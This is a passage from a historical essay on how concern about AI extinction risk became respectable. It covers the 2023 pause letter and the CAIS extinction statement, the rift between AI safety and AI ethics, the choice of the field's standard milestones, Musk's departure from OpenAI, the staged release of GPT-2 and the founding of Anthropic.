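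The signatories cited OpenAI's own recent statement in support, which said that at some point the most advanced developers might need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now."

*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) drafted the open letter calling for a pause on AI development after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The letter had more than 1,800 signatures by 31 March, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and eventually reached 31,810. Some early signatures were false, including those of Yann LeCun and China's president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. FLI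 said that somebody had shared the letter on social media before it was ready to publish, and that people had maliciously added names.

The genuine signatures are also hard to interpret. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories for *Why They're Worried*, a student project at MIT. They heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Most wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.

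The sample was small and self-selected, as the students pointed out. Still, these were early signatories, many of them experts. If they could sign a detailed letter while rejecting much of it, a signature on a vaguer text would be even weaker evidence of what the signer believed.

### Hinton leaves Google

At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton left his job at Google so that he could speak more freely about the potential harms of AI. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and LeCun for work on neural networks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reprinted a remark of his in its newsletter, in which he said he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or longer, but "Obviously, I no longer think that."

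Deep-learning researchers had been able to dismiss Bostrom as a philosopher and, as David Krueger recalls, Russell as old school. They could hardly dismiss Hinton that way, since he had helped found their field and had given up a job at one of the companies he was warning about. Some critics of the industry were still unimpressed. In a coalition letter that the advocacy group Free Press published the following week, they complained about former technology executives who became "fly-by-night activists" after profiting from the systems they had created.

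### Twenty-two words

CAIS published its statement on 30 May. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks on the same scale. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported in the New York Times that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed.

The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio signed, but LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, and Meta's other leaders did not. The Center for AI Safety avoided FLI's trouble with false names by confirming signatures by email or through personal contact.

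Several people from earlier parts of this history signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Peter Norvig and Shane Legg had helped to organise the San Juan conference, and John Schulman had co-written "Concrete Problems". Perhaps the most surprising was Eric Horvitz, by then Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who had convened the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. Signatories from outside the usual circle included the environmental writer Bill McKibben, and Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng, who led AI institutes in Beijing.

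Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that he kept the statement short to unite experts who were worried about powerful AI but might disagree about the specific dangers or how to address them. He said a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. In the preamble, CAIS says it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

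Hendrycks also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced their concerns only in private. Scott Alexander had used almost the same phrase about Asilomar six years earlier, but existential risk took up only part of one Asilomar principle. The 2023 statement was entirely about extinction, and newspapers around the world put it in their headlines.

### What a signature was worth

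Within two days, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed the statement, said publicly that he didn't believe what people took it to mean. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He had read the sentence as a comparison. He thought AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and that matching the effort people put into future pandemics was "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have focused on the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements.

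Schneier was probably unusual, since the statement is only 22 words long and explicitly mentions extinction. But people who believed in the risk could still disagree about almost everything else. The statement gives no probability, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and at 50 per cent could both sign it. It doesn't specify a cause, which could be a system that escapes human control or a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. It also doesn't propose a remedy. Altman favoured government licences for the largest models and an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, but another signatory might have thought that his company should stop.

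The philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. Schneier agreed. They had no survey to support this, but it is consistent with the statement the signatories endorsed.

The statement proved that hundreds of prominent people were willing to name the risk in public. Hendrycks had complained that even AI researchers believed there were only "a handful of doomers", and that was hard to believe after 30 May. The statement is strong evidence that discussing extinction was socially acceptable, and fair evidence that many of the signatories believed in the risk. But CAIS gathered supporters rather than polling a sample, so the list can't show how common the belief was among AI researchers in general. In *Existential Risk?*,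 a letter to readers from Andrew Ng's teaching company DeepLearning.AI, the writer expressed great respect for some of the scientists who had signed but didn't understand why they feared extinction.

### From laughter to Bletchley

A few months before the statement, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, laughed at the idea that AI might cause extinction. Governments took the idea more seriously by the summer. In May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss regulation, and Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for government intervention. After the statement came out, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared it on Twitter and said his government was "looking very carefully at this".

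In its newsletter, CAIS also pointed to a new American research plan that called for work on the "existential risk" from AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. The newsletter appeared only a week after the statement, and officials can hardly have written a national plan in that time. The White House meeting also came before the statement. ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and the statement gave politicians a short, respectable sentence to quote. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament that September.

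*Big bang, low bar*, an article on public discussion of risk, notes that the question had reached "surprising tables", including those in the White House and 10 Downing Street. In November, Sunak hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration. It acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but avoided the word "extinction" and placed no binding duty on any company. Britain also announced a public institute to test advanced models. This was a modest step, but it cost money, and the 22-word statement had not proposed it.

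### The quarrel with AI ethics

FLI's pause letter cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, to support its claim that AI poses profound risks. The "parrot" in the title is a model that strings likely words together without understanding them. Four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter.

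They replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru had founded. They argued that the harms of "so-called AI" are already here and result from what people and companies do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They also wrote that they were "dismayed" by how many computing professionals had signed the letter (quoted in Axbom, 2023).

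Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher FLI had cited, objected for a different reason. Her work was about existential risk, but she argued that existing AI could already worsen the dangers of climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI doesn't need to reach human-level intelligence to do this. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, answered that citing someone in support of a sentence didn't mean they endorsed the letter. Citations normally work that way, but most open letters don't have them, and readers could easily have counted the cited authors as supporters.

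Many critics argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the pause letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now", according to the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. After the CAIS statement, Alex Hanna and Bender wrote in Scientific American that the present harms include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. The editors of Nature told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

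Critics also argued that talk of extinction serves AI companies. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), which tries to explain each camp to the other, describes how this could work. A product that might end the world sounds extremely powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. Companies that warn of the danger also gain influence over the rules, and established companies may be able to afford requirements such as Altman's proposed licences more easily than new companies can.

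FLI and CAIS both replied that people can worry about more than one thing. FLI listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers among its concerns, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. CAIS backed several proposals from the AI ethics community, including one from AI Now to make developers legally liable for harm. Some people on the other side agreed that the concerns were compatible. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* describes a rival statement whose signatories included Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser who supported the statement, wrote that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both needed urgent attention.

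The charge of commercial motives fits the executives better than the academics. Hinton had just left Google, and Bengio and Russell had helped with a letter asking the same companies to stop. A warning can also be true even if it is useful to a company. But *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* also argues that academics can help companies without intending to, and the academics' good motives don't answer that criticism.

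These charges stem from a disagreement about probability. Most people in AI safety think someone will eventually build systems nobody can control, while many in AI ethics think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. Any money or attention the risk receives is wasted if it is negligible, but if it isn't, people who work only on present harms may be, as some AI safety researchers put it, rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The two groups also had older grievances. Ethics researchers had struggled for funding, and some had lost their jobs after raising concerns, often at companies that later spent heavily on alignment. Safety researchers remembered being mocked as crazy.

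### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years and how large their impact would be.

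If warnings of extinction distract people, those who read them should rate present harms as less serious than the control group did. The differences between the two groups were:

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–5 scale | +0.18 | not measured this way | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
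| Impact, 1–10 scale | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the drop in perceived impact in the second study supports the charge. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the third study. The headlines did work as warnings, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But participants still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

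These experiments are good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers who worry more about one risk must worry less about others. However, Myers West was talking about regulation and enforcement, and a survey of people who have just read five headlines can't show what a regulator does with a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same reservation and lists funding and expertise among the questions still open. The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper is therefore broader than their evidence. The critics have mostly asserted, without measuring it, that money and official attention moved away from present harms.

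### How far apart are the two fields?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the split between AI safety and AI ethics through co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and narrowed these to 6,442 on safety or ethics, using keyword lists and then a language model. About 45 per cent contained only safety terms, 46 per cent only ethics terms, and the rest both.

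Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with a single paper. In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. Random pairing would give roughly half for two fields of about equal size, so the divide is real. Researchers were also harder to link across fields. Chains of up to five collaborations connected 16.9 per cent of the pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

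Their claim that the connection is fragile has less support. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was still 86.4 per cent when the labels were shuffled. Nearly all of this dependence on a few people therefore comes from the general shape of the network, and research networks often have a few very busy hubs.

Just over half of the authors in the network, 2,328 out of 4,564, had used terms from both safety and ethics. The published collaboration percentages fit together exactly if every author counts as one or the other, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left these people out or assigned each of them to one field. Either choice could make the gap look wider than it is. They also don't compare safety and ethics with other neighbouring specialities, which may be just as separate without any quarrel.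 Co-authorship can show that researchers seldom write papers together, but not whether they dislike each other.

### A larger request in 2025

On 22 October 2025 FLI called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists and the public were satisfied, a bigger demand than the six-month pause. People who signed the 2023 extinction statement could accept the danger without endorsing any particular response, but signing the 2025 statement meant asking governments to stop what several companies had openly set out to do.

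AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted over 15,000 by that evening, and the total later passed 134,000. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but many of the other signatories were new. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) highlighted Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump. FLI's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also prominently featured Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

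The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* quotes one signatory who said that FLI's proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense". He described it as a request for adequate safety measures, given that the developers themselves saw a significant chance of extinction. Three of those developers had signed the 2023 extinction statement, but the prominent supporters listed at the top of FLI's announcement included nobody who ran a leading AI company.

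## Why were these five events chosen?

The standard story's milestones don't include the two events in this history with the most signatures, FLI's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence and its 2023 pause letter. The 2025 call may just be too recent. The pause letter's omission is harder to explain, because the letter came out only two months before the extinction statement and Yoshua Bengio signed both.

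No committee picked the five milestones. They emerge when several people's tellings overlap, so we need to explain a pattern that nobody planned. There are five plausible explanations:

- Each milestone left a document that later writers could cite, often with a list of names.
- In each one, established people or institutions lent their prestige to the cause.
- Each one let people see that others agreed with them.
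- Organisers and beneficiaries wrote the first histories, often for donors and recruits.
- Timelines, courses and career guides then repeated those histories.

All of these look convincing if we check them only against the milestones. A better test includes five events that the story leaves out: the AAAI panel of 2008–09, the pause letter, DeepMind's 2016 Go-playing program AlphaGo, ChatGPT, and "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind.

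### Testing the explanations

A citable document helps an event stay in the historical record. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 essay, draws on a table of 323 events since 2005, each backed by a primary source, and warns that the number of events in a year reflects how much the author collected, not how much happened. Such a table could easily include an open letter but never an informal promise made over dinner in San Juan.

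But nearly all the omitted events left documents too. The AAAI panel had a written report and a list of 25 eminent members. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* nevertheless omits it, counting only five events between 2005 and 2012, each the founding of an organisation. Rice and Naik also omit the panel from their *Timeline of AI safety*. Their entry for February 2009, the month the panel met, is Yudkowsky's launch of the discussion site LessWrong.

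Insider authorship has a similar weakness as an explanation, because almost everyone who organises an event writes the first account of it, as AAAI, DeepMind and OpenAI did. The explanation works better if it covers only AI safety organisations. MIRI described San Juan to its donors, and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called "Concrete Problems" a milestone on the day Google announced it. FLI calls its own Asilomar principles formative. However, FLI also wrote the first account of the pause letter. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had both worked on "Concrete Problems", co-wrote the 2017 paper.

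Repetition can keep an event in the story, but it can't explain how the event got there. It can also make a claim sound more certain. In a July 2015 post for MIRI, written on the eve of a fundraiser, Soares hedged when he called San Juan the turning point. Rice and Naik credited him but left out the hedge. In 2026 *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which calls the usual history of the field "too tidy", stated that "the turning point is January 2015" and only then credited Soares.

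Visible agreement explains the choice of San Juan, Asilomar and the extinction statement well. It also helps explain why the statement became a milestone and the pause letter didn't. The letter made disagreement visible, since the companies kept training, researchers whom FLI had cited objected, and some signatories admitted they rejected much of the text. But the explanation fails for *Superintelligence*, because AI researchers publicly disagreed about the book. Oren Etzioni attacked it, for example, and Stuart Russell defended it.

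Some of the entries in this table are judgement calls:

| Event | Milestone? | Citable document | Prestige lent to the cause | Agreement made visible | First history by AI safety insiders | In *Timeline of AI safety* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Puerto Rico | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Concrete Problems" | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |
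| Asilomar principles | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Extinction statement | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| AAAI panel | no | yes | no, lent to the sceptics | yes, among sceptics | no | no |
| AlphaGo | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Human preferences paper | no | yes | a little | no | partly | no |
| ChatGPT | no | barely | no | no | no | yes |
| Pause letter | no | yes | yes | mixed | yes | yes |

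Prestigious backing best distinguishes the five milestones from the omitted events. All five milestones had it, and among the omitted events only the pause letter clearly did. An Oxford philosopher wrote *Superintelligence* and a university press published it, researchers at Google and OpenAI wrote "Concrete Problems", and the heads of leading companies signed the extinction statement.

The 2017 paper had a large practical effect, but that counted for little in the choice of events. In its experiments, people compared pairs of short clips of an AI system's behaviour and chose the better one. The researchers trained a second model to predict these choices, then used its predictions to reward the system. OpenAI later used a version of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train ChatGPT. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that the number of papers on the method rose from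 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, by which time researchers treated it as standard machine learning, not as a safety topic. The paper changed how companies build AI, but they could use its method without any eminent person vouching for the danger.

The pause letter is the one case that doesn't fit the prestige explanation. It asked companies to stop work, whereas none of the milestones required anyone to give up something they valued. The explanation would fit all ten cases if we added this difference as a condition, but that fit would be weak evidence because the condition comes from looking at the exception.

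It also works less well on new cases. Stuart Russell lent his prestige to the cause with *Human Compatible* in 2019, and FLI held a third big conference that January, again in Puerto Rico. Neither event required much of people, and neither is a milestone. So an event seems to need prestige to enter the story, but prestige isn't enough.

The milestones also bring in new kinds of supporters in an order that makes a good story: first a philosopher, then senior academics and a rich donor, then working engineers, and finally the heads of companies. By 2019 Russell had been a supporter for years, so his book didn't add a new kind. Asilomar fits this pattern least well, since it drew mostly the same kinds of people as San Juan, in larger numbers and with more sceptics. Insiders also leave it out more often than any other milestone.

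### Whig history and the AAAI panel

In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), the British historian Herbert Butterfield criticised colleagues who described the past as progress towards the present. They praised revolutions that had succeeded and sorted people by whether they had helped or hindered progress. He named this habit after the Whigs, the English party whose victories such historians tended to celebrate. Butterfield wanted historians to ask instead what people had been trying to do, given what they knew.

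The AAAI panel belongs to the history of how AI safety gained acceptance, even though its members rejected the main worry. FLI's 2015 letter cited the panel as a precedent, and Eric Horvitz, who convened it, eventually signed the extinction statement. The panellists' scepticism was reasonable in 2009 because machine perception hardly worked yet, although a Whig history of AI safety would treat them as either obstacles or irrelevant.

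Butterfield's criticism also applies to how people remember the successes. In June 2015, a month before Soares wrote of a turning point, he said he expected anything from a passing fad to billions of dollars for the field over the next five years. People who know how things turned out can easily forget that he thought both were possible.

An account can be Whig history and still be true, since every event in it may have happened as described and progress does sometimes occur. But Whig histories tend to leave out people who changed direction or had other aims, so the label is a reason to look for them.

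### Asilomar as an invented tradition

*The Invention of Tradition* (1983), edited by Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger, collects essays about customs that look old but aren't, such as Scottish clan tartans. Hobsbawm defined an invented tradition as a set of practices, usually symbolic or ritual, that teach values through repetition and imply continuity with a suitable past.

FLI's 2017 conference at Asilomar could be compared to two earlier meetings there, the biologists' in 1975 and the AAAI panel's in 2009. Reporters chose the biologists' meeting, a comparison that suited FLI much better. It suggested that AI researchers belonged to a tradition of scientists who restrain themselves, although nobody at the 2017 conference had stopped any work.

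Repetition also mattered, because a meeting looks more like a founding moment once it has successors. In their entry for the 2019 conference, Rice and Naik call it a successor to those of 2015 and 2017, "both of which were important milestone conferences".

Hobsbawm's definition fits only loosely, because nobody pretended that the 2017 conference was old, and people also meet at Asilomar because it is a conference centre. But the definition helps to explain why the Asilomar principles are better known than their later influence would justify.

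### San Juan as a field-configuring event

Work by the management scholars Joseph Lampel and Alan Meyer gives more support to the standard story. In a 2008 article, they described "field-configuring events", temporary gatherings such as conferences, trade shows and award ceremonies that shape how a profession or technology develops. These events bring together people from different organisations and combine some ceremony with unplanned conversation. People leave with contacts and reputations that they can use elsewhere.

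San Juan fits this description closely. It brought professors, company researchers and donors together for four days, and FLI came away with a letter, a list of research priorities and money for grants. A professor curious about AI safety might have arrived knowing nobody else in the subject whose opinion mattered to colleagues, and left knowing several such people and having somewhere to apply for funding. Lampel and Meyer's idea therefore makes it plausible that a four-day conference could matter.

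It doesn't cover most of the list, however. *Superintelligence* and "Concrete Problems" were publications, and CAIS collected signatures without holding a meeting. The reasoning may also be circular, because scholars can most easily recognise a field-configuring event after the field has changed. FLI held a meeting in much the same format in 2019, but Rice and Naik record no letter, principles or grants from it.

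### How newcomers learn the story

In spring 2022, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began to study how AI safety spreads its ideas. Their paper, "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", appeared in 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina's term "epistemic culture" refers to the practices through which a group produces knowledge and passes it on.

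*From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) describes how the team read the founding texts on existential risk. They then identified the research, fellowships and community projects that funders were paying for, and described what the money had produced. They began with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived foundation financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried.

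The researchers concentrated on four sites:

- Online forums and career advice, such as the job boards of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, give someone who has just read *Superintelligence* people to talk to and then a choice of jobs.
- Forecasters predict when AI will reach particular benchmarks, and if it gets there early, some people in the field treat this as a reason to fund more safety research.
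- Safety researchers study such problems as alignment and unexpected new abilities in larger models.
- Prize competitions offer up to $1 million for papers or code, and some take place within academic computer science conferences.

Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one, and that the merged community's four activities reinforced one another. The original communities had formed around effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. A growing number of newcomers had no connection to these ideas, but Ahmed argues that they still had to pass through institutions shaped by people who held them. She worries about an "epistemic monoculture", in which one set of ideas crowds out the others. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly warns that researchers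 may have lost some of academia's strengths by building their own intellectual world.

This supports the claim that career guides and forums can pass a shared history on to recruits, but it doesn't show that they pass on all five milestones. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a 2024 episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed described a "canon" that consisted of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's books on effective altruism and the long-term future. Of these, only *Superintelligence* is one of the five milestones.

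The study also fits the prestige explanation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Ahmed and her colleagues found the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. In an interview that Hendrix published in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed said she and some colleagues had seen forum users suggest playing down a project's links to effective altruism. That suggestion makes sense if the users expected an outsider's name to be more persuasive than their own.

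An obvious weakness of the method is that a team that starts with grants from a fund devoted to effective altruism and longtermism will naturally find a community devoted to those ideas. Ahmed and her colleagues also chose not to examine parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in any depth. Many young fields have their own forums, prizes and favourite books, so without that comparison we can't tell whether AI safety is unusually closed.

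The special issue wasn't neutral either. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they wanted to publish work about power that had struggled to find a home, and to push back against pressure to be less critical. The contributors reviewed one another's papers, which is a rather insular form of review. Ahmed also wrote in 2023 that the idea of safety behind the Bletchley summit looked "hundreds of years" ahead, but many people in AI safety feared a catastrophe within decades or sooner. On the podcast, she herself mentioned some who expected disaster or utopia in three to five years.

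Other researchers describe a less unified field. In interviews with 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but more opposed such views than the interviewers had expected. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that even the simplest definition of the field, as work to prevent or reduce harm from AI, conflicts with how its members talk about it. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology paper, treats AI safety as a space between fields, where people with mixed credentials connect universities and companies.

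These findings don't quite contradict Ahmed, because people can argue about everything important and still use the same forums, apply to the same funders and recommend the same books. But the findings make it less likely that one tight-knit group controls the field's history.

### A defence of the selection

Prestige is a sensible criterion for choosing events in a history of how AI risk became respectable, because that history should focus on moments when respected people vouched for the cause. AlphaGo showed that AI was improving quickly, but people could admire its play without vouching for AI safety.

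Some of the milestones also changed what people could say or fund. After San Juan, 24 lead researchers who hadn't attended won grants from FLI. A White House press secretary laughed at the idea of extinction from AI, and within months the president of the European Commission read the CAIS statement aloud to the European Parliament. The statement probably contributed to this change, though it wasn't the only reason.

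Every short history, including the critics', has to leave things out. Ahmed told Overthink that ChatGPT's release was "the main thing that happened" to make people worry about AI. Later in the conversation, she said AI safety wouldn't have caught the public's attention without hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists. Both causes are plausible, but she doesn't weigh one against the other.

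It is also easy to give ChatGPT too much credit. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* says that AI governance "exploded after ChatGPT", and reports that funding for it rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. But funding had already reached $10.3 million in 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 30 of that year. More than half of the increase therefore came by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was about a month old.

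The five milestones fairly list the occasions when AI safety gained standing, but they are a poor guide to why people changed their minds, because they leave out improvements in AI and leading researchers' earlier dismissal of the danger after considering it. Adding the AAAI panel and ChatGPT would correct much of that and keep the history short enough for a newcomer.

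## What is missing between 2017 and 2023?

The first four milestones fall within thirty months, between July 2014 and January 2017. The standard story then skips more than six years to the extinction statement. In those years Elon Musk fell out with OpenAI, the company split again, and MIRI abandoned its main line of research. The field's newest big donor turned out to be a fraud. Bostrom and FLI, who together produced three of the five milestones, both had to explain themselves publicly in January 2023.

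People who skip these years leave out successes as well as embarrassments. In *Timeline of AI safety*, Rice and Naik list a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million in 2019 for a new research group, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both were larger than Musk's famous gift of $10 million.

### Musk leaves OpenAI

In February 2018 OpenAI (2018) announced that Musk would leave its board to avoid a potential conflict of interest, since Tesla, his car company, was doing more work on AI. A year later Musk gave different reasons in a tweet, saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI about its development and had to deal with "a painfully large number" of engineering and manufacturing problems at his other companies, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Left OpenAI to Focus on Tesla, SpaceX* (2019). In April 2026 he testified in court that he had left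 the board to focus on SpaceX and Tesla, according to The Star's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* (2026).

These reasons may all be true, but emails that OpenAI published in 2024 suggest a fight over who would be in charge. By September 2017, Musk and the other founders had agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, and Musk had registered one. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman then wrote to him that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as people in all areas. They reminded him that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which all three feared Demis Hassabis might create at DeepMind. They also admitted that they hadn't objected sooner because they had let the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions. Musk replied that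 the email was "the final straw".

The following January Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and proposed folding it into Tesla. Brockman answered that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". He thought OpenAI should keep it by trying its best to remain a nonprofit and by putting more effort into safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Musk left three weeks later.

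In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit's control, in which investors could make a limited profit, up to 100 times their investment for the first backers. OpenAI's leaders later told Musk that they had seen no alternative, given how much capital they needed. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Musk complained in a tweet, quoted by Fortune (2023), that OpenAI had become a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". He had a point about how far it had moved from its founding promise, though he had registered a company of his own, which makes it hard to believe that he objected to profit itself. His lawsuit didn't settle the matter, because the jury found that he had sued too late (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*).

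Safety doesn't seem to have been what mainly divided them. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified that he told Musk at a staff meeting that racing to build AGI was unsafe, and that Musk called him a "jackass", according to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra. Achiam's colleagues later gave him a small trophy with a golden jackass on it, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety." Achiam testified years afterwards and in support of his employer, so Musk might remember the exchange differently.

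Musk's exit complicates the standard story but doesn't contradict it. Everyone in the quarrel talked as if powerful AI could go terribly wrong, roughly as you would expect from that story, but they concluded that people like themselves needed billions of dollars to build it first.

### Nine months with GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a new language model, GPT-2, but declined to release the full version. Its researchers had trained the model on eight million web pages to predict the next word, and found that it could often write a page or more of coherent prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released a version less than a tenth of the size for other researchers to study. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model "an experiment"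 and wasn't sure it was right.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. The May version had 345 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The August version had 774 million, and the full version in November had 1.5 billion. OpenAI's report on the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the gaps between releases gave its staff time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

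Researchers disagreed about whether withholding the full GPT-2 model was "a smart precaution" or "a publicity stunt", according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). EFF, a digital-rights group, took no position on the decision itself but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out the case for release, mainly because few people had argued that side carefully. OpenAI had acknowledged from the start that others could reproduce its work, and in August 2019 two young computer scientists from Brown University did so and published their own full-sized version.

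When OpenAI released the complete GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The delay may have helped prevent misuse, or the model may never have been good enough to interest a serious propagandist.

The standard story could easily have included this event, because a leading company held back a product over safety, if only for nine months, and put up with some ridicule for it. Taking action is the highest level of respectability. But OpenAI was worried about fake news and spam, not about losing control of GPT-2. The episode therefore supports the claim that companies were starting to take precautions, but it is nearly irrelevant to whether they believed AI could cause human extinction. It also gave critics an early reason to suspect that companies warned about their products to advertise them.

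### The departures that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and helped start Anthropic. Fortune (2026) counts seven former OpenAI leaders among the company's founders, and one of the others was Chris Olah, who had written "Concrete Problems" with Dario Amodei.

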